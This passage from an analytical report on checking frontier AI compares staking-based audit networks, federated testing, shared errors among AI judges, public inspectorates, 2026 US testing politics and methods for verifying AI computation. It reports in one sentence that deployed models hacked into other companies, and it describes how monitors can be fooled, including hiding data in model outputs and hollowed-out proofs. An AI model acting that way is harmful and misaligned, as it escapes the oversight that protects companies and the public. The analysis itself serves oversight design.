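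Three other provisions could support more checkers. Verifiers may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, which would give small groups work even if a few large ones signed all the reports. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, and could use this power to bring in a second verifier. A larger group of developers, those that spend at least $1 billion on AI, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety rules, and these auditors would not need a licence.

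The bill would, however, centralize recognition of checkers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could no longer impose their own requirements that developers undergo third-party audits for catastrophic risk, and names Illinois's law as one the bill targets. One national standard would spare verifiers the cost of qualifying in many states, which might help small ones. But a verifier refused by the Under Secretary could not turn to state-required audits for business instead.

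Fathom itself doubts that competition suits every kind of oversight. It wants more verifiers everywhere, but says that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary checks more naturally than the mandatory ones it favours for catastrophic risks. It also leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several. Participants in its workshop found that the market had not yet reached scale because industry demand was weak and investors were hesitant. A legal duty to undergo verification would create demand, but with about five buyers it would not by itself make room for many competitors.

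### Paying strangers to vote

Under licensing, an official decides who may check. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing that official with a network of auditors who deposit money and lose some of it when they vote badly. The network audits reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Auditing these traces is a much narrower job than auditing a company.

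Software first breaks the reasoning trace into small pieces, from the overall goal down to single calculations, and maps how they depend on one another. In a calculus solution, for example, a computer algebra program can check each integral, while a language model assesses whether the chosen method makes sense. Human experts take the hardest questions. Each auditor sees only a few pieces, so none can copy the developer's whole chain of reasoning.

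| Auditor | Share of checks | Assumed error rate | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | 60–70% | 0% | $0.001–0.01 |
| Language models | 25–35% | 5% | $0.01–0.10 |
| Human experts | 5–10% | 30% | $1–10 |

For each piece, the network draws a panel at random from auditors of the right kind. An auditor's chance of selection is proportional to its *stake*, the money it has deposited. Members submit scrambled votes and reveal them only after voting closes, so nobody can copy the majority. The piece passes if members holding at least 66 percent of the panel's stake approve it. A blockchain records the result.

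In Huang and colleagues' example, an auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote, and one with a poor reputation has a 50 percent chance of losing 8 units for an incorrect one. An honest expert who errs 30 percent of the time can then expect

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per vote,

while someone who always votes incorrectly loses 4. But "correct" here means agreeing with the panel. An expert who alone notices a real fault faces the same fine as a cheat. The network also slips in test questions with known answers, which can reward an honest dissenter, but somebody has to write those questions and keep them secret.

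Huang and colleagues claim that the network reaches correct results even when 30 percent of its human auditors are dishonest. The proof assumes that the programs and language models are never dishonest and that auditors make their mistakes independently. One worked example is also wrong. For panels of five human experts, with a 30 percent honest error rate and 10 percent of experts dishonest, it gives a sound piece of reasoning an 84.7 percent chance of getting the four votes it needs. The formula printed just above it gives about 39 percent.

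By the same arithmetic, the network does better when a piece is faulty. With equal stakes, four of the five experts would wrongly approve it about 7 percent of the time, or about 20 percent if 30 percent of experts were dishonest. Small human panels are therefore prone to rejecting good work, and they become noticeably worse at stopping bad work well before dishonest experts reach a majority.

Huang and colleagues report that the network was 72.4 percent accurate on mathematics, coding and general-knowledge questions, 4 to 18 percent better than the methods they compared it with. It still worked when 20 percent of its auditors were corrupt. In a separate test on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, requiring the network's approval for risky steps cut the rate of harmful actions from 8.2 percent to 0.4 percent. The paper gives little detail about how most of these experiments were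 run. They measured how well the network audits and did not test whether control of it would stay spread out.

The audit system that Huang and colleagues propose may still recentralize. An auditor with ten times the stake of another is about ten times as likely to join a panel, and its vote then counts ten times as much. They acknowledge that wealthy participants may come to dominate, and propose capping stakes and requiring geographic diversity. But an owner who can register under several names can easily evade a cap, as Kwon and colleagues' theorem about open blockchains would suggest, so somebody must check identities. Every audit would also depend on the software that splits the trace, for which Huang and colleagues suggest GPT-4 or a specially trained model, and a mistake at that stage would reach every panel.

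Other supporters of decentralized AI accept that the technology alone is not enough. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Counterweights and Complementarities* that using a blockchain does not guarantee decentralization, which depends on design, governance and implementation. Hu and Rong note that systems that allocate votes by token holdings tend to favour the rich and have low turnout.

### One test at many sites

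In federated evaluation, institutions test models on their own data, without a market or a wager. The medical testing platform MedPerf used it in 2022 to compare models that outline brain tumours in scans. The protocol specified the task, the scan format and the scoring method, which were packaged as software that every hospital could run. Each hospital downloaded the package and the models, prepared its own scans, ran the test and sent back its scores, which the organizers combined.

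Whoever combines the scores has considerable influence over the published result. Suppose a model succeeds for 90 percent of 900 patients at one hospital and 50 percent of 100 patients at another. It scores 86 percent if every patient counts equally, and 70 percent if every hospital does. If the second hospital keeps its result private, the published score is 90 percent. All three figures are correctly calculated, but a buyer at a small hospital would draw different conclusions from them.

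The international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI, has divided up tests in a similar way. In one joint exercise led by Singapore, participants from countries including Japan, France and Kenya tested two models in ten languages. They translated a common set of prompts and had both an AI judge and human annotators assess the answers. Speakers of Kiswahili can spot a harmful answer that a tester working only in English would miss. But if the common prompts didn't cover a danger, it would go untested in every language.

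Here again, the testing was spread out, but a small group wrote the protocol. This is less worrying than one group controlling the tests, because others can inspect a published protocol. If the organizers announce the scoring rule in advance and release each site's results, a rival can also recompute the total. Members can take turns writing the protocol, too. The aggregator then does a useful clerical job, and the other members can replace it if it does the job badly.

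### Which rules could keep checkers numerous

Advocates can therefore answer the economic arguments for concentration, which depend on costs and rules that governments can change. In Sutton's simple model, where all checkers offer the same thing, cutting the sunk cost of entry to a quarter doubles the number of checkers a market can support. A government could lower that cost by building a secure testing facility for all licensed checkers to use, or by letting a group qualify to check only biological risks.

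Design could also change who picks the checker. Fathom reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has proposed pooled funding and safeguards against companies shopping for a lenient evaluator, while OpenAI would let developers retain their own auditors. If a regulator assigned five developers to verifiers and allowed each verifier only one developer, there would have to be five verifiers, and a majority would require three of them. But a verifier with one client has a short record and less business to lose, and the earlier arguments from Diamond and Strausz suggest that relying parties would have less reason to trust it.

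Rules on access and formats affect how easily a developer or insurer can switch checkers. Li and colleagues call for common standards in decentralized AI so that users do not get locked in to one vendor. In auditing, a standard record of past tests would let a new checker build on the old one's work. Voluntary standards may not be enough, since some chat services adopted XMPP and then shut out other providers. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give their verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request. Once hired, a little-known verifier would have the same right of access as a famous one.

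Cheaper audits might do more than any of these rules to keep many checkers. In the earlier example, eight insurers would pay $2 million each to check a model separately, or $16 million in total. Sharing one checker would cost them $5 million, with $2 million for the check and $3 million to keep the checker honest. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a check to $200,000 but the cost of keeping a shared checker honest stays the same. Separate checks would then cost $1.6 million in total and a shared one $3.2 million, so the insurers would save money by each doing their own.

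AI may not cut costs that evenly. A language model can read a million lines of logs overnight, but a reluctant company may still withhold them. If large verifiers spend heavily on AI tools to outdo one another, the sunk cost of competing will rise. Still, the example shows that relying parties delegate to a single checker because checking is expensive. If it becomes cheap enough, they may go back to doing it themselves.

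### When auditors share an AI judge

However, if eight insurers ran the same AI model over the same evidence, they would get the same opinion eight times. Kohli's results from a panel of nine AI judges suggest that using different models might not help much either.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. They compared this with how often the two would match if each picked among the wrong answers at random.

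| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair on Helm, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An auditor would have gained almost nothing by using one of these models to check the other's verdicts.

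Random choice is a weak baseline because some questions have a tempting wrong answer that many people would also choose independently. Not all of the overlap therefore comes from shared training or design. The cause makes little difference for oversight, because if every auditor's model gives the same wrong answer, the auditors will all miss the same fault.

Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers, as many evaluators now do. The judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company, so an auditor who uses one of a developer's models to grade another may get inflated scores.

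Shared errors make the calculations behind networks like TRUST badly wrong. Suppose five AI auditors each miss 5 percent of faults, and a faulty piece passes if at least four of them approve it. About 3 in 100,000 faulty pieces pass if the auditors err independently, but 5,000 in 100,000 pass if they all miss the same faults. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent errors, and suggest drawing AI auditors from different model families.

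Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested that remedy on 15 models from five families. They looked at how often two models both accepted the same false claim, which they call false agreement. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

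The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. With an error rate of 20 percent for each model and a correlation of 0.4, false agreement is 10.4 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.3 lowers it only to 8.8 percent. Halving both error rates instead lowers it to 4.6 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. They conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing a second model. This partly answers the worry that accurate models share their errors, because they make fewer mistakes, even if a larger proportion of those mistakes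 coincide.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. A regulator could use such pairs to test auditors' AI tools before licensing them. But the method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because a tester who doesn't know the right answers can't distinguish these from cases where both models are correct.

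The surest way to avoid shared AI mistakes is to use evidence that does not pass through a language model, such as a program that checks a calculation or a person who interviews the staff. Programs are cheap, but they can settle only questions with definite answers. Huang and colleagues estimate that a human check costs about a hundred times as much as one by a language model. The more that oversight by many checkers relies on people to keep it independent, the less it benefits from the falling cost of AI audits.

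## The case for a few accountable bodies

Skilled people will probably remain the expensive part of checking AI, so a country may be able to afford only a few checkers who do it well. Supporters of strong public agencies would not see this as a great loss. Airline passengers accept a single safety regulator, and if it fails them, legislators can question its officials, courts can review its decisions and the government can replace its leaders. On this view, the number of checkers matters less than whether the public can find out what they did and hold them accountable.

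### Where public bodies do the checking

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to see when public bodies do the checking themselves and when they leave it to private firms. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

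Four factors make up what Stein and colleagues call *criticality*, and they chose a rough yardstick for each.

| Factor | What it asks | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | How much harm could leaked audit evidence do? | Government secrecy classifications |
| Costly verification | How hard is it to confirm a company's claims? | How invasive the tests are |
| Uncertain risk | How well do experts understand the danger? | Length of technical standards, and the share still in draft |
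| Harm to outsiders | How badly could a failure hurt third parties? | Ratings in a national risk register |

They rated each factor low, medium or high, then ranked the industries and compared the ranking with the share of auditing done by public bodies. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the industry. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation both had high criticality and heavy public involvement. Private firms did most of the auditing of company accounts and radio devices, where there are many more audits to do and a failure does less damage.

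This is a pattern among nine cases, and Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. They assume that a regime works if its auditors suit the industry's risks. They also acknowledge that political history partly determines who audits what.

AI's place in the ranking is unclear. On a scale from 1 to 3 that averages the four factors with three others, such as how much news coverage an industry gets, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66 and accounting 1.43. Stein and colleagues put AI anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could be a little more critical than accounting or more critical than anything else they studied. Later events make the low end harder to defend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that their models had hacked into other companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

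Stein and colleagues recommend that a public body carry out the most critical tests, such as those that need access to a model's inner workings or could reveal how to build a weapon, with help from specialists it appoints. Under public supervision, private firms could audit a developer's management and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks. The public body's share of the work might shrink with time. In aviation and medicine, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer guidelines, and later handed some of the auditing to private firms.

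Stein and colleagues estimate that in a country the size of the United States, the public body would need hundreds of staff. They scaled the number of audit staff at other regulators to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, $25 billion. Aviation's staffing implied 600 to 900 people, medical devices' 100 to 200, and accounting's fewer than 30. They call these figures rough approximations, and the answer depends on which industry AI resembles. The five frontier developers may be too few to support a competitive market of verifiers, but one agency can manage that workload.

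### Secrets, blame and the weakest checker

A thorough check can create dangers. An evaluator who coaxes a model into explaining how to make a pathogen now has a record of the explanation, and may also hold a copy of the model. Suppose each organisation with a copy has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. If ten organisations have copies, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 percent.

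That argument is weaker if each checker works for a different developer, because only one outside body then holds each model, as with a single inspectorate. A single inspectorate would also be a more tempting target, since one break-in could expose every developer's secrets.

Having one body also makes it easier to assign blame. When several checkers each examine part of a model, each can say the fault was in somebody else's part. If a single agency approves a dangerous model, the legislature knows whom to summon for an explanation. Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

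With only one checker, a developer cannot shop around for a lenient one. Suppose each checker has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that the faulty model is approved |
|---|---|
| One checker | 10% |
| Developer may try five checkers until one approves | 41% |
| All five checkers must approve | 0.001% |

Real checkers may be worse than this if they lower their standards to win clients, as has happened in some other industries. But the table also shows that the problem is letting developers choose their checker. If a regulator assigned the checkers or required several approvals, having five of them would do no harm and could do a lot of good.

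Unlike Strausz's certifiers, a public body has no future profits to lose by being dishonest, so the public has to rely on law, secure funding and outside scrutiny to keep it honest.

### One inspectorate for rival states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, shows that governments hostile to each other can accept the same inspector. Its staff check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both supported its inspections, although they disagreed on most other issues.

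The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors have the right to visit, take measurements, and install cameras and seals. The inspectors report through the agency's head to a board of 35 member states, which can refer a country to the United Nations Security Council. Rival states sit on the board together, so no one government controls the verdict. The IAEA therefore centralizes testing but leaves judgment to many states.

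Inspections by the IAEA have not always been enough to stop a country from building a bomb. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. North Korea refused a further inspection, and the agency could not compel one. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA is also not always the only inspector. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 that inspects both countries alongside the IAEA.

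As with nuclear weapons, a few governments fear what the others are building in AI and would not trust one another's word. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections, and an AI inspectorate would be of little use if it exempted the United States and China. Nuclear material is also easier to account for, because inspectors can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, whereas copying a model leaves the original intact.

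### The risks of relying on one body

A developer facing a single checker has only one organisation to win over. Developers also start with considerable influence, because much of the expertise is in the companies. Stein and colleagues suggest that the most difficult evaluations might need a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer itself. Such a team would know the model well, but its officials might come to share the developer's point of view.

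A single body's mistakes also affect every developer it oversees. Suppose five developers' models share a hidden flaw, and any checker has a 10 percent chance of missing it. One agency that examines all five models has a 10 percent chance of missing the flaw in all of them. If five independent checkers take one developer each, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one misses the flaw, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. Any checker that finds the flaw can warn the others.

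Political control is a third danger, and the one on which the United States provided the most evidence in 2026.

### Federal testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the Department of Commerce that began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government had also renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said the country needed independent, rigorous measurement to understand what frontier AI meant for national security.

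One public body, CAISI, now had access on paper to the models of five leading developers, but it had little money and even less power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million for the year, while the British government's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. IFP, a think tank, estimated that the work the government had assigned to CAISI would cost up to $84 million. No law required developers or other officials to act on its findings.

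The White House could also easily overrule CAISI. In April it removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The report linked the decision to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a letter of June 26, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because other researchers build on its results (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

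The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) called for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It left the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, to decide which models count as "covered". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

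Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and launched it widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when companies have seen what may happen to those who resist. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could secretly favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a powerful model. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the controls, but that its results had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and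 business leaders fought over.

The government finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline and declined to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Developers' staff would have limited access to a model during the review, and the government would keep detailed logs of who used it. Various officials would run the review instead of a single agency, which weakens the argument that concentrating oversight at least makes it clear whom to blame.

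Officials gave little explanation for the secrecy. The order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for coverage, which makes some sense because a published test is easier to train for, but it does not classify the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that one official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A columnist at Semafor suggested that there was not yet much to hide. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the tests secret but publish a simple measure, such as computing power, so developers know whether they face a review.

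Smaller developers complained that they did not know where they stood. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but many smaller companies were not invited to the August briefing. Those who attended had to rely on memory because the White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026). The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan reports that this might help their developers by sparing them a review, but that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Nolan does not name these developers, so it is unclear how common this worry is. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

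Supporters of public oversight can fairly reply that this system lacked most of what makes the IAEA acceptable.

| Feature | IAEA | U.S. federal testing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty, plus an agreement with each state | Executive order and voluntary agreements |
| Access | Inspectors have a right to enter | Developers choose to take part |
| Judgement | Board of 35 states | NSA director decides coverage; various officials review |
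| Rules | Public | Shown to invited companies |

The American case is therefore poor evidence against a well-designed agency, and better evidence of how quickly a government can weaken one that has no legal protection. Within about two months, the White House had replaced CAISI's director and stopped its public reports, neither of which needed a vote in Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the office harder to abolish, but nobody would be required to follow its advice.

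A second public body under a different government offers another kind of protection. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported some in private. The White House cannot order the British institute to stop publishing, but it might be able to cut off the institute's access to American models. It was still unclear in mid-October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

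## Can computing be verified without a trusted party?

A government can silence its own inspectors, and a developer can try to win over a private auditor, yet everyone else has to trust what these checkers report. Anyone can confirm that 7 × 13 is 91 by redoing the calculation, without relying on a trusted party. If it were as easy to check what AI chips had done, no checker would become indispensable.

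Researchers have proposed four main ways to check a computation that took place on somebody else's machines.

| Method | How it works | Whom it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | A checker repeats randomly chosen pieces of a training run | A computing centre that both sides trust, the chip maker, and whoever keeps the register of chips |
| Refereed delegation | Two parties do the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement | One honest party that can afford the whole job |
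| Cryptographic proof | The developer attaches a mathematical proof to the result | Whoever records which model the proof should be about |
| Secure hardware | The chip signs a statement of what software it loaded | The chip maker |

At best, these methods show what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that states could perfectly verify compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and still find that the rule did not make anybody safer. Somebody would have to judge the rule's effect on safety separately.

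### Repeating part of the work

Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, so a checker can't simply do it again. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed repeating small parts of it:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and records a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the model changes.
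2. The developer keeps a full record of the training, including the data, the settings and a series of saved copies of the model, called *checkpoints*.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the developer for the training record behind each one.
4. They choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training from the first to the second, and see whether they end up close to where the developer did.

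To pass the test, a developer who had trained a forbidden model would need to invent a false training history that led to the same fingerprint. Shavit thinks this would probably be very hard, but nobody has proved that it is, and other researchers have fooled earlier versions of the test.

Sampling works best against large violations, because they leave traces on many chips. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run the size of GPT-3's at a company with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 chips a year. For a run 400 times as large, 60 chips a year would be enough. Shavit also estimated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs about 30 times the size of GPT-3's would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

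Those inspectors would still depend on other institutions. Developers won't hand over their models and data, so the repeat has to happen in a computing centre that both sides trust. The chip maker has to refuse to sign any built-in software that leaves out the logging. An international consortium has to keep a register of who owns each chip, or a developer could train a forbidden model on chips nobody knew about. The register is feasible partly because chip production is concentrated. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

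Later proposals aim to let rivals guard the same equipment against each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the checker supplies and runs the computers in the shared centre, while the developer's side guards the building and controls what leaves it, so each side relies mainly on its own people. The proposal also adds devices outside the AI chips, such as power meters that could show whether the developer was doing more computing than it had declared. A simple meter is easier to make secure than a fast chip, and meters could be fitted to chips already in use, whereas replacing 4 million insecure AI chips might cost $120 billion.

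*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a system in which the AI developer and the checker never have to trust the same processor. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash the traffic and send the checker only the hashes. The checker could later demand the data behind any hash and have it replayed in a secure facility. Passive splitters on the optical fibre would give the developer a copy of everything the checker received, so the developer could confirm that no secrets were leaking. Where the system needs random numbers, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two. The result is random as long as either side chose randomly.

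The checker doesn't need to replay everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent.

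Nobody has yet tested the full device. It would be useless if the developer had a hidden cable or radio link, so somebody would have to physically monitor the site. A developer could also hide messages in the model's answers by making choices that look like ordinary rounding noise. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

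### Two runs and a referee

Another approach is to pay two parties to do the same job and compare their answers. If the answers differ, a referee has to find out which party is wrong without doing the whole job a third time.

Suppose the job has 1,048,576 steps, and the parties start from the same point but end with different results. The referee asks each for a hash of its work after step 524,288. If the hashes match, the first disagreement came later, and if they differ, it came by that step. Either way, the referee can rule out half of the steps. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, repeating this 20 times leaves a single step, which the referee carries out to see who got it wrong.

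Ran Canetti and co-authors developed this method for ordinary computer programs and called it *refereed delegation*. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI for the company Gensyn. Hashing a large model after every step would be slow, so the system compares several checkpoints at once. The parties then repeat only the disputed stretch, with more frequent checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints a round, the job above would take four rounds, and each party would repeat about 1 percent of its work. The referee then narrows the dispute to one operation within the step, such as a single matrix multiplication, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

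An honest party wins under this system even if nine dishonest ones oppose it, whereas in a majority vote nine colluding or equally mistaken checkers would defeat the tenth. But if all the parties are dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong answer, and if they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute will arise. Arun and colleagues say the system needs enough providers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre.

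The honest party must also be able to afford the entire job. If a training run costs $500 million, the referee may need only an ordinary computer, but the second party must first spend another $500 million repeating the run. Most organisations that could do this are AI developers or large cloud companies. A rival developer would have a good reason to look for cheating, but the first developer would have to give it the training data. Refereed delegation is more practical for smaller jobs, such as confirming a model's published score on a safety test. A university could afford to rerun that test, though it would still need access to the model.

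Both parties' chips also have to produce exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the answer. With three digits of precision, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips add in different orders, so two honest parties could disagree and each appear to be cheating.

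Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of arithmetic operations. It added 67 percent to the time needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on one type of NVIDIA chip and 374 percent on a smaller chip. They showed that it worked on single chips, but the largest training runs use many thousands together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has since released software that makes a large commercial model's results exactly repeatable, reportedly with little slowdown. Exact agreement is easiest when both parties use identical hardware, but then any flaw or back door in it could give both the same wrong answer, and the referee would see no disagreement.

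### Proofs that anyone can check

A cryptographic proof lets others verify a computation without rerunning it. The developer rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. Anyone can check the proof, usually in less than a minute. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, those numbers stay secret, so the developer can prove what its model did without revealing the model.

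Producing the proof is the slow part. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured how much longer it takes than the computation itself. They tested one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters and one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. Input length is measured in tokens, the word-like pieces a model divides text into.

| Task, 7-billion-parameter model | Input length | Time to produce the proof | Multiple of the plain computation |
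|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, answering | 1,024 tokens | 33.6 seconds | 341 |
| One layer, answering | 2,048 tokens | 47.8 seconds | 249 |
| One fine-tuning step | 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000 |
| One fine-tuning step | 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 |

If proving a full training run cost 5,000 times as much as performing it, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $500 billion. A developer could instead publish hashes of every step during training and later prove only a random sample, an approach that Xia and colleagues list among the open problems. Proving one step in 5,000 would roughly double the cost of the run. A run of 1,048,576 steps would need about 210 proofs, which would have an 88 percent chance of exposing a developer who falsified 1 percent of the steps, but only a 2 percent chance if the developer falsified one step in 10,000.

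Proofs about a model's answers are taking less computation to produce. Attestable, a company that sells them, reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable had not disclosed its proof system by mid-August 2026. Without that disclosure, outsiders cannot examine whether a false proof might pass, so anyone who accepts the proofs has to trust the company.

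Other methods prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof of one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a method that takes milliseconds but rests on weaker assumptions. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer proves that the finished model performs as well as claimed, without proving each step of its training. An auditor chooses the test inputs, and the computation required does not grow with the length of the training run. This would help an insurer who doubted a developer's test scores, but not a government that wanted to know whether the developer had trained on forbidden data.

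Even a full proof can mislead someone who misunderstands what it covers. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a developer keeps a model at its full stated size but chooses its internal numbers so that most of the computation does nothing. The proof is valid, but the customer in effect gets a much smaller model. Anyone relying on the proof therefore needs a record of which model the evaluators tested, to check that the proof and the safety report cover the same model. Many parties could keep identical copies of that record, which makes it easier to distribute than an auditor's opinion. But proofs about declared work would still not detect a second, secret data centre.

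### Following a signature back to the chip maker

Secure hardware is much faster. The idea is to build the checker into the chip, which reports what software it is running and signs the report so that nobody can alter it. This is called *attestation*. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how it works on NVIDIA's AI chips:

1. NVIDIA gives each chip a unique secret key, fused into the hardware, and a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
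2. When the chip starts up, its hardware hashes the software that it loads and signs a report containing the hashes.
3. The checker follows a chain of five certificates, each of which vouches for the one below it. The chain starts with a root certificate that NVIDIA signed itself.
4. The checker compares the hashes in the report with reference values for approved software, which also come from NVIDIA.

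Checkers keep their own copy of the root certificate, so a hacked computer can't give them a false one, but the certificate still comes from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes another service that checkers can use to find out whether a chip's certificate is still valid. Intel lets customers examine the report with their own verifier instead of NVIDIA's cloud service, but that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from anyone else on its networking devices (NVIDIA, 2026).

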